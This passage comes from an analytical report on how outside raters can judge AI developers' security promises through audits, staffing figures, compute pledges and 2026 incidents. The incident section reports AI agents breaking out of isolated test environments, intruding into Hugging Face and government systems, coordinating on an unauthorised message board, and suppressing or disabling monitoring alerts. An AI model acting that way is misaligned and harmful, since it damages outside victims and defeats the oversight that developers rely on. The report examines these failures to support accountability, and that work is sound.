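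Nobody has proved the allegations in public. The accuser is anonymous, and Delve says the leaked material came from someone who bought its product under false pretences. Still, part of Delve's own account is uncomfortable for the company, because it describes giving customers a draft report before the auditors test the controls. Shared standards could explain why many reports list the same controls, but not why so many companies would go through a whole review period without any personnel changes. Oliver, an accounting commentator, had not verified the claims when writing *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* but found them specific enough to take seriously. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory. On its *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA says it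 is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor.

The accounting profession was worried about weak reports before the accusation against Delve became widely known. In *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026), auditors described dozens of software vendors promising SOC 2 in weeks or even hours. One auditor, Terry O'Brien, said anyone could compare five of the suspect firms' reports and find them identical apart from the client's logo. In May, AICPA told the accountants who inspect other firms' work to look at several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, where they see signs of trouble (*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Journal of Accountancy, 2026). If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are the same for every client, the work doesn't meet professional standards. Under that guidance,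 Delve's point about standardisation would excuse similar lists of controls but not identical testing.

No one knows how common worthless reports are. Pawlicki says that most companies hire credible firms, and a leading AI developer can easily afford one. For developers of that size, a sound report on the wrong system is probably more common than a fabricated one.

DeepDelver's claims about trust pages may matter more to outside raters. DeepDelver claims that Delve filled in a customer's page before the customer had done any work, and that the page listed a penetration test that never took place. A company writes or approves its own trust page, so the page is a self-report even when it carries an auditor's logo. A rater has independent evidence only after seeing the certificate or report, or confirming it with the issuer.

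### A procedure for reading a certificate or report

The same five checks work for a SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate, though an outsider will often have to stop partway through.

1. **Scope.** Write down the systems, sites and services that the document names, and compare them with the places where the weights are. Look for subcontractors that management carved out. If the scope names only a product, give no credit for training or research systems.
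2. **Period.** Note when the auditor's evidence ends, and list what has changed since, such as a new data centre, a new cloud partner or a new head of security. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Security programmes change more slowly than models, but a report on 2025 is poor evidence about a cluster that opened in 2026.
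3. **Exceptions.** Find the tests that a control failed, and management's response. Also check whether the accountant qualified the opinion, which means that some part of the system did not meet the criteria. A few minor exceptions with dated repairs can raise confidence in the report. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises readers to be curious when dozens of organisations all report zero incidents.
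4. **Auditor.** Check that the accounting firm has a licence, or that an accreditation body recognises the ISO certifier. Then look at the firm's size, its peer review, and whether a software vendor brought it the client. If the report is available, see whether the auditor inspected systems or mostly asked staff questions. Comparing it with another client's report from the same firm will often reveal a template.
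5. **What the company withholds.** List the missing pieces, such as the statement of applicability or the results of the tests. Record the affected requirements as unknown.

Suppose a developer's trust page lists a SOC 2 Type II report for its API, covering a period that ended in June 2026. A well-known accounting firm confirms that it issued the report, but the developer won't share it. A rater could reasonably give partial credit for access controls and for detection on the customer-facing system. The rater would still know nothing about insider threats, outside attack testing, or the training cluster. The report is also some evidence of capacity, because the developer's staff ran a set of controls for months and answered an auditor's questions about them.

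If the developer then shared the report and it covered the training cluster, raters could replace most of those unknowns with grades. Raters should ask for the report even when they expect a refusal. A developer can offer to show it under a non-disclosure agreement, and a published rating can record whether it did.

### Standards that developers declare they have met

Developers' own security standards focus on protecting model weights, but the developer usually decides whether it has met them. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights and early limits on how much data can leave its systems. These two are similar to controls RAND recommends, and a SOC 2 auditor would not normally look for them. On relevance alone, the announcement is better evidence for the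 example promise than any certificate in the table.

Anthropic judged its own compliance, which is a weakness. The policy then in force, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, called for independent validation of the threat modelling and an audit of a sample of the controls, which resembles the testing in a Type II report. An outsider would need to know who did this work, when, and what they found. Anthropic was also free to narrow the standard in the same month that it declared the standard met, whereas a certification body can't change ISO 27001 to suit a client.

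OpenAI's controls for models at its High threshold cover areas such as access management, the supply chain and monitoring, and its 2025 framework provided for regular checks by outside auditors. But OpenAI hasn't said what level of security is enough, so announcements of its High safeguards and of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards mean different things, and a rater can't use them to rank the two companies.

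Internal checks are often missing from the frameworks too. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers 0% for involving internal auditors in their 2025 frameworks. They also note that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to word their frameworks carefully, but the fines are small for the largest companies.

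A self-declared standard is stronger evidence if a rater can find outside confirmation of any part of it, such as a named testing firm confirming that it tried to reach the model weights. Brundage and colleagues propose going further and having independent auditors with access to confidential information verify developers' security claims directly. Until a claim has had something like that audit, raters should treat a declaration of ASL-3 or High security as a detailed self-report.

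### The US defence department's experience with contractors' word

The US defence department once relied largely on contractors to vouch for their own security. Those that held sensitive but unclassified government information had to implement 110 NIST security requirements by the end of 2017. In July 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not doing so consistently. The requirements they failed to meet consistently included basic ones such as multifactor login and strong passwords, and contracting offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before awarding the work.

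The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. Contractors at Level 1, which covers 15 basic practices, still assess themselves every year. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements, and for many contracts an accredited outside assessor must check them every three years. Government assessors handle Level 3, which adds protections against more capable attackers. The department began adding the requirement to contracts in November 2025, more than six years after the audit, and scheduled wider use of outside Level 2 assessments to start on 10 November 2026.

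A case that the US Justice Department settled in March 2025 shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its actual score was −142. According to the Justice Department, the company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle.

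One case can't show how often companies exaggerate, and prosecutors tend to pursue the bad ones. Many defence contractors are also small firms with few security staff, while a leading AI developer has more money and a strong commercial motive to protect its models. But the inspector general found basic failures even though the contractors had a fixed list of 110 items and faced legal liability for false claims. AI developers write their own lists and can change them, which leaves more room for both honest error and exaggeration.

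If an AI developer obtains a CMMC certificate for its defence work, raters can read it the same way they read other security certifications. The assessor will have examined the systems that handle the government's information, but the model weights may be on other systems.

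## Reading staffing and budget disclosures

A developer needs staff and money to run its security controls. Graders who use the Centre for the Governance of AI's rubric must judge whether a developer has committed enough time, money and talent, but developers publish little that would help them do so. Some figures become public through surveys, job advertisements, resignations, testimony and share-offering documents. Few of these figures can show that a developer is able to keep a promise, though occasionally one shows that it can't.

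### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent a questionnaire to the nine companies in its AI Safety Index, and it published the answers with the July edition. Nine of the questions concern safety practices, frameworks and teams, but none of these covers spending. In one, the institute asked each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work, and estimate how many full-time researchers and research engineers they have.

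| Company | Technical safety teams it named | Headcount it gave | How far it said it had implemented its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight subteams and projects under two leaders | None | In progress |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | None | Substantially |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | None | Fully |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | None | Substantially |
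| Z.ai | A Safety Center for product safety | "10+" | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Did not return the survey | | |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the only number, and it is a minimum. The team could have 11 members or 40.

Companies that chose "substantially implemented" were supposed to list what was missing and when it would be ready. Anthropic and Meta both chose that answer and listed nothing, so a rater can't tell whether the unfinished parts include the promise being rated.

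OpenAI has voluntarily disclosed that its non-profit foundation made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and in March 2026 promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within 12 months. OpenAI says the resilience money supports independent testing, industry standards and safety research, so a rater shouldn't count it towards the company's own security budget.

Survey answers can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI listed Preparedness first among its subteams, but by August it was disputed whether Preparedness still existed as a team.

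### System cards, job advertisements, departures and testimony

Developers publish system cards for most major models, describing how they tested them. For staffing, the cards are most useful as a record of who did the work. OpenAI told the institute that its GPT-5.5 card covers evaluations by Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, and the American and British government institutes. METR chose not to test that model directly, partly because it lacked the capacity, so staff shortages at outside testers can also delay a developer that plans to rely on them. If a card gives the number of testers or hours, raters should record it, because they can compare the hours with what a promise requires.

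Job advertisements show which posts a company has approved but not yet filled. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), Anthropic was hiring 32 AI safety and security specialists that July to prevent misuse such as weapons development, cybercrime and fraud. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, so a rater should check the advertisements themselves. Even if the number is right, the vacancies could be new posts or replacements for people who left. They also seem to concern misuse more than theft of model weights. A rater who saves the company's jobs page every month can see how long each post stays open, which is better evidence of whether the company can hire than the number of vacancies.

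Departures are easier to see because researchers often announce them. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman, after the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. A rater can't work out from a list of names what share of the staff has left without also knowing how many stayed and how many joined. A quiet departure isn't reassuring either, because former staff may have a financial reason not to criticise the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back vested equity from people who criticised it, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never done so and was changing the paperwork.

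Testimony can include numbers that no company would volunteer. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. That number is close to what raters need for the first requirement, limits on who can read the weights. However, Saunders had left by early 2024, so his account describes the company only up to then.

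### Share-offering filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public normally files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An accounting firm audits the annual accounts in it, and investors can sue over false statements, so its financial figures are much stronger evidence than figures in a blog post.

Three owners of leading AI developers have started the process of listing their shares, and two of their filings are public. Anthropic (2026) announced its S-1 on 26 October. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. OpenAI's filing is still confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and Parekh wrote in October that its offering was expected in 2027. OpenAI must publish its filing at least 15 days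 before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

Press reports on Anthropic's S-1 focused on its finances and warnings. The company had $16.3 billion in revenue and an $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the loss to an accounting revaluation of notes as the company's value rose. He puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. None of his ten main takeaways gives a safety or security budget.

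The 335 pages could still include a figure for safety or security, so a rater should search the notes to the accounts and the description of the workforce. American accounting rules require a total for research and development but no separate line for safety or security, so a missing figure wouldn't be suspicious. SpaceX's filing is harder to use because the company also has rocket and satellite businesses. A rater could learn little about xAI from a security total unless SpaceX split it by business.

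The filing does help raters judge whether Anthropic can afford its safeguards. For example, 15 more security analysts at $500,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year, or about 0.006% of its cash. If Anthropic fails to staff a safeguard of that size, the likely reason is a shortage of suitable people or a choice about priorities.

The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are weaker evidence, because companies list almost everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic wrote that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports, and that people might seek jobs there under false identities. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the filing also warns of losing key staff. SpaceX's filing has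 38 pages of risk factors to Anthropic's 93, and OpenAI's is still confidential, so a rater shouldn't mark Anthropic down for disclosing more.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, that was to spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models, and experiments on large models use a lot of it.

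The promise was less precise than it sounded. The 20% applied to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. If the total grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the compute over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation (Kahn, 2024), quotes a source who said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

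OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than 11 months after announcing it, and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. Half a dozen people familiar with the work told Kahn that the team had never received close to 20%. It had an ordinary allocation that the company reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra graphics processors between reviews. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

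Fortune's sources were all anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or equity. Leike supported their account when he said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem got worse after Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and Altman returned, but another said it had been there from the beginning. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions. After Leike resigned, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model, but they didn't give a compute figure.

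There is good evidence that the team was short of compute. Whether OpenAI strictly broke its promise is harder to establish, because it could have claimed until 2027 that most of the compute was still to come. In practice, disbanding the team meant the promise would not be kept. If OpenAI had promised a set number of processor hours per quarter and then published the hours used, outsiders could have seen the shortfall within months.

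OpenAI had the chips, but the team couldn't get access to them, which under the rubric is a failure of empowerment rather than a lack of resources. Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's allocation. A rater who saw only a headcount of 25 would have missed both facts.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company had already moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers had also rotated out of model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams had paused most new features. The effort began in early April, before the July incidents that the post mainly covers, because the security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences.

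Anthropic's move of 150 engineers to security work was temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* could easily have misled readers, since it describes Anthropic as "seconding" the engineers, as if the move were just starting. A rater who relied on it might have credited the company with 150 extra security staff when most of them were probably back on product work.

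The figure is still useful evidence of capacity, because it suggests that Anthropic can move a large group quickly and put security ahead of new features. If all 150 people worked on it for three months, they contributed about 37 person-years. Some of the results match the requirements for protecting weights, such as fewer accounts with standing access to them and computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default. A temporary team can build controls like these and hand them over, but watching for intruders at night is ongoing work that needs permanent staff.

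The number is self-reported, and Anthropic hasn't published the criteria or said how many of the 150 worked on security rather than reliability or privacy. A rater also can't add the 150 to the 100 or more employees that Amodei said in November were moving to safety projects, because some people may be in both groups. The need for so many extra people suggests that the regular security staff was too small for the workload that spring.

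### Why headcounts mislead

A safety headcount depends on who the company includes. The Future of Life Institute asked about research in fields such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities, and it told companies to count each person once, under their main team. That count could leave out engineers who guard model weights, or a product engineer who spends a day a week on misuse filters. Anthropic writes in its roadmap that many of its safety goals need large efforts across different departments, and a count of its safety teams would miss the people in other departments who do that work.

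Researchers and operators also do different jobs. Anthropic has a team that researches safeguards and a broader Safeguards organisation that builds the deployment infrastructure, runs the safety mechanisms and maintains the user policies. Z.ai's "10+" people work on jailbreak prevention and classifiers for its products, while most of the groups OpenAI listed do research. OpenAI's superalignment researchers were studying how to control future systems, so they wouldn't have added to the staff available for a night shift. Even if OpenAI had given a number ten times as large as Z.ai's, it might still have had fewer people doing the work Z.ai's team does.

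An employee headcount can understate how many people work on safeguards because it leaves out contractors. If a developer hires a security firm to watch its systems overnight, for example, those analysts won't appear in that number.

Even an accurate staff count becomes a poor guide to capacity if the workload grows. In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks for its models faster than it could vet them. Software flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to judge each one. In April Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them during the freeze. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

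A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Ten reviewers who work 35 hours a week and spend 15 minutes on each flag can clear 1,400 flags a week. If the number of flags doubles every four months, the company will need 80 reviewers within a year, unless it automates some of the judgements or reduces the flags. The company could truthfully report that it had tripled its safety staff that year and still be further behind than when it started.

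### When a number rules a promise out

Some promises require a minimum number of staff, however the developer defines "safety staff". For example, a developer might promise to have three people on duty at all hours: one monitoring the systems that hold the model weights, one reviewing misuse alerts, and one with the authority to order a shutdown.

The earlier figure of 4.2 people for one post assumed 40-hour weeks with no absences. Holidays, illness and training reduce a 40-hour week to about 35 hours, so one post needs 168 ÷ 35 = 4.8 people.

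| Posts filled at every hour | Hours a week | People at 40 hours, no absences | People at 35 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 336 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 504 | 12.6 | 14.4 |

Three posts need about 15 people. If the developer discloses that the responsible team has ten members, the team can supply only 350 of the 504 hours needed each week, so it can't keep the promise. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the 35-hour assumption, because ten people would have to average more than 50 hours a week all year to cover the posts.

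Before relying on this, a rater should check that the ten are the whole team, with no contractors or helpers from elsewhere. The rater should also check that the promise is for people who are awake and working, because a company can cover nights with far fewer people if they are on call at home. The last thing to check for is automated monitoring, which can reduce the number of posts, although the new classifier Anthropic uses in its tests still alerts a human after it blocks an action.

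Some staffing figures are too vague to test a developer's other claims. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has a safety team of "10+" and a round-the-clock duty roster for AI emergencies. The team size doesn't contradict the roster claim, because "10+" has no upper limit and the roster may include people on call or from other teams.

Raters can use the same arithmetic to check deadlines. In its example framework, METR suggests that before releasing a model with dangerous biological or chemical capabilities, a developer should verify that "thousands of hours" of attack testing can't find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any harmful request. Ten testers working 35 hours a week need more than eight weeks to do 3,000 hours, so a developer with only those ten can't do all the testing in the month before release.

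Suppose the developer discloses a team of 30. They can supply 1,050 hours a week, more than twice what the three posts need. But if 18 are researchers, the other 12 can supply only 420 hours, which is too few. Those 12 might all work in one time zone, have contracts that don't allow night shifts, spend their days on repairs, or lack permission to shut anything down. OpenAI presumably had enough people to watch the model that attacked Hugging Face, but it hadn't set up monitoring for that model.

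A rater can use a headcount only to mark a promise as "ruled out" or "not ruled out". To give credit for round-the-clock cover, the rater would need more direct evidence, such as a published shift pattern, an auditor's sample of the rotas, or an incident report showing that someone responded promptly at three in the morning.

### The EU Code's duty to allocate resources

Developers can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks resources appropriate to those risks, including staff, money, information and computing power. They also agree that their management bodies will oversee the allocation. A signatory that treated a safety team as OpenAI treated its superalignment team would therefore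 have to account for it under the code.

The Code sets no minimum headcount or share of spending, so the company decides what is "appropriate", and regulators make their own judgement if they question that decision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Outsiders can see which companies signed the Code but usually not what resources they allocated. Signatories give their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. METR's example framework, which is based mainly on the Code, has a section on "Allocation of appropriate resources" under which the developer publishes summaries "as necessary". A company could follow that example without releasing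 any staffing figures.

A rater can give a signatory credit for accepting the duty and record its resources as unknown. The rater can also ask how many posts the developer keeps filled at every hour and how many people share them, which is a smaller request than asking for a budget. Those two numbers would be enough for the staffing calculation and would help a thief much less than a description of the defences.

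## Using past incidents and missed promises as evidence

Certificates and headcounts describe a developer's preparations. An incident shows how some of those preparations worked on one occasion, and a missed promise shows what the developer did when an earlier commitment came due. Raters had many examples of both in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests or training.

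These incidents are relevant to promises to protect model weights, even though none was a theft of weights. A company needs much the same isolation, monitoring and emergency response to contain its own models as to keep out thieves.

### What to ask about an incident

A rater should first check whether the developer had promised the control that failed. If a developer promised round-the-clock monitoring and an intruder went unseen for a week, the incident is direct evidence against its ability to keep that promise. The failure of a control the developer never promised is weaker evidence, mostly about the general competence of its staff.

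Who noticed the incident also matters. If the company's own monitoring detected it, the monitoring works at least some of the time. If a victim or an outside researcher had to tell the company, the rater should lower the company's score for detection.

How long a developer takes to detect an incident depends mostly on its skill, staff and tools. How long it then takes to warn the people affected depends mostly on willingness and clear procedures, since sending a warning takes little effort.

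Finally, a rater should find out what the developer changed and whether the change worked the next time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, what caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a rating published soon after an incident will rely on provisional answers.

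The table applies these questions to the main cases of 2026.

| Date | What happened | Control that failed | Who noticed | Who learned, and when | What the developer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent read non-public statistics on Australia's Medicare portal | Limits on what a model can reach during testing | OpenAI, in a later review, by 12 August | The government on 10 September, the public later that month | Promised to notify affected parties immediately |
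| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Isolation of the test environment | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July | The public, from Hugging Face on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July | Shut down the main model involved and tightened isolation and monitoring |
| Late July (date of the vendor's warning) | Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside systems | Isolation of tests that involved a shared vendor | The vendor, by its own account | The public, from Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 6 August and Google in September | Anthropic searched past transcripts for similar cases |
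| 20 September | An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run | Isolation of the training environment | OpenAI, within minutes | The public, the same month | Staff stopped the run about two hours later |
| 28–30 September | An OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder in a meeting room | Protection against insiders | Employees, after about two days | The public, on 13 October | Called the FBI and dismissed the engineer |
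| Around 1 October | An OpenAI agent got into a New South Wales government system | Limits on what a model can reach during testing | OpenAI | The state government, within 48 hours | Cited the case as evidence that its new monitoring worked |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that agents taking a cybersecurity test reached the public internet on 8 July from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

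On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details that the agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while responding to the break-in. OpenAI's monitoring had therefore caught the agents misbehaving in its own systems but had missed their attack on another company.

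OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions, then resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. The link with Hugging Face was found 55 days after the first of these signs.

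These dates help a rater grade the second requirement for protecting weights, round-the-clock detection and response. The security tools raised alerts, and someone was on call to receive them, so OpenAI had the basic equipment and some staffing. OpenAI's weakness was deciding what the alerts meant and who could stop a test.

OpenAI's admission that it hadn't been monitoring the model concerns a different kind of monitoring, which checks what the models do and how they reason. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted failing to monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI already had a system in its products that did this kind of monitoring. When it later ran that system on some of the incident's records, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

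Once OpenAI had made the link, it moved fast. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. A rater could reasonably give OpenAI a low grade for how well it spotted intruders in its research systems in July 2026, and a better one for its emergency response after senior managers got involved.

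The incident is also consistent with OpenAI's SOC 2 report on its products, because OpenAI says the attack did not affect customer data or the products' availability. The agents were in the research environment, so a rater who had marked that environment as unknown could now give it a poor grade.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR after six days on site. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside their scope, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their work therefore supports OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour, but the dates on which staff noticed and dismissed the warnings come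 from OpenAI alone.

I would still be inclined to believe those dates, because a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes.

 The admissions may still be incomplete, since a company can admit some mistakes and leave out worse ones.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case is useful because documents from the victim's side are public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that an Australian minister released in November. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

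Detection therefore took nearly eight weeks, and notification took another four. The first delay shows that OpenAI wasn't watching these runs closely enough. The second delay has little to do with technical skill. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that staff had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for technical contacts.

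OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the breach, because the victim hadn't noticed it. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the company agrees that the breach might never have come to light without its email. A developer that hadn't searched its records, or had kept quiet about what it found, would have a cleaner public record.

Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, and notifies affected parties before it fully understands what happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is also reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. The warning in the New South Wales case came within 48 hours, which fits his account of early notification.

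The incident on 20 September gives a more mixed picture. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is right, OpenAI had cut its detection time from weeks to minutes but still lacked a fast way to act on an alert, a weakness close to the one its June and July responses had shown.

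The complaint also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. No court has tested the allegations.

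### One testing vendor and four developers

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, says that breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were a single issue, and that it told all four in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the public learned of them in stages. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's announcement to 30 July and the earliest of its misconfigured tests to April. Meta said on 6 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to an Associated Press brief on SHOOTonline. Google was the last to disclose, in September.

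Ofonagoro (2026) had pointed to the common vendor in August, in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. The incidents belong mainly under the fifth requirement, control of suppliers, and are weaker evidence about each developer's own engineers. Adding one incident to each company's total would count the same fault four times.

The shared cause makes the disclosure times easier to compare. If Irregular's account is accurate, the companies received the same kind of warning at about the same time, and one published within days while another took until September. That difference is more likely to reflect willingness than skill, although some cases may have needed longer investigation. Irregular's account is also a self-report, since it has an interest in how people understand a fault in its own tests.

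Anthropic later told the Australian hearing that it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. No outsider has checked that result. Even so, the search suggests that Anthropic keeps detailed records and can examine them in large numbers, as a company would need to do after a suspected theft.

### Leaks and suspected thefts

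Few public cases involve someone trying to take a developer's secrets, and those cases bear most directly on the insider-threat requirement.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of trying to intercept conversations with a hidden device. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, employees found a recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer, who has not been convicted, had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data.

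The case counts against OpenAI because it had hired and trusted someone who allegedly spied on it, but it also counts in OpenAI's favor because the company found the device quickly and called the authorities. Two days is fast compared with an earlier case at Google. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes charges from March 2024 that an engineer had uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year. Prosecutors said Google learned of some of the uploads in December 2023. But anyone might stumble on a recorder in a meeting room, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI would notice someone copying files sooner than Google did.

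Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) relays, in Romanian, a November Reuters report on access inside OpenAI. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had warned managers and the board about broad access to internal documents and weak checks on internal software. Much of the company's code was in one shared store, where employees could read about projects unrelated to their own. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive projects are in separate systems with restricted access and that the shared store doesn't contain model weights.

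Together, the report and William Saunders' 2024 testimony about hundreds of engineers suggest that broad access was a long-standing habit at OpenAI. They don't show that the same people can still reach the weights, and OpenAI specifically denies that the shared store would help them do so. One source said that in August OpenAI had moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, much as Anthropic had moved 150 product engineers in the spring.

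### Why incident counts mislead

OpenAI's record in 2026 can look very different depending on what counts as an incident. The California complaint says that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. At that scale, "incident" must cover many events far less serious than a break-in.

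Even with a fixed definition, a count depends on how much a company discloses. Suppose one developer is capable and another is weak, with the made-up probabilities in the table. Nobody has measured the real ones.

| Illustrative figures for one year | Capable developer | Weak developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Share of breaches it discloses | 80% | 30% |
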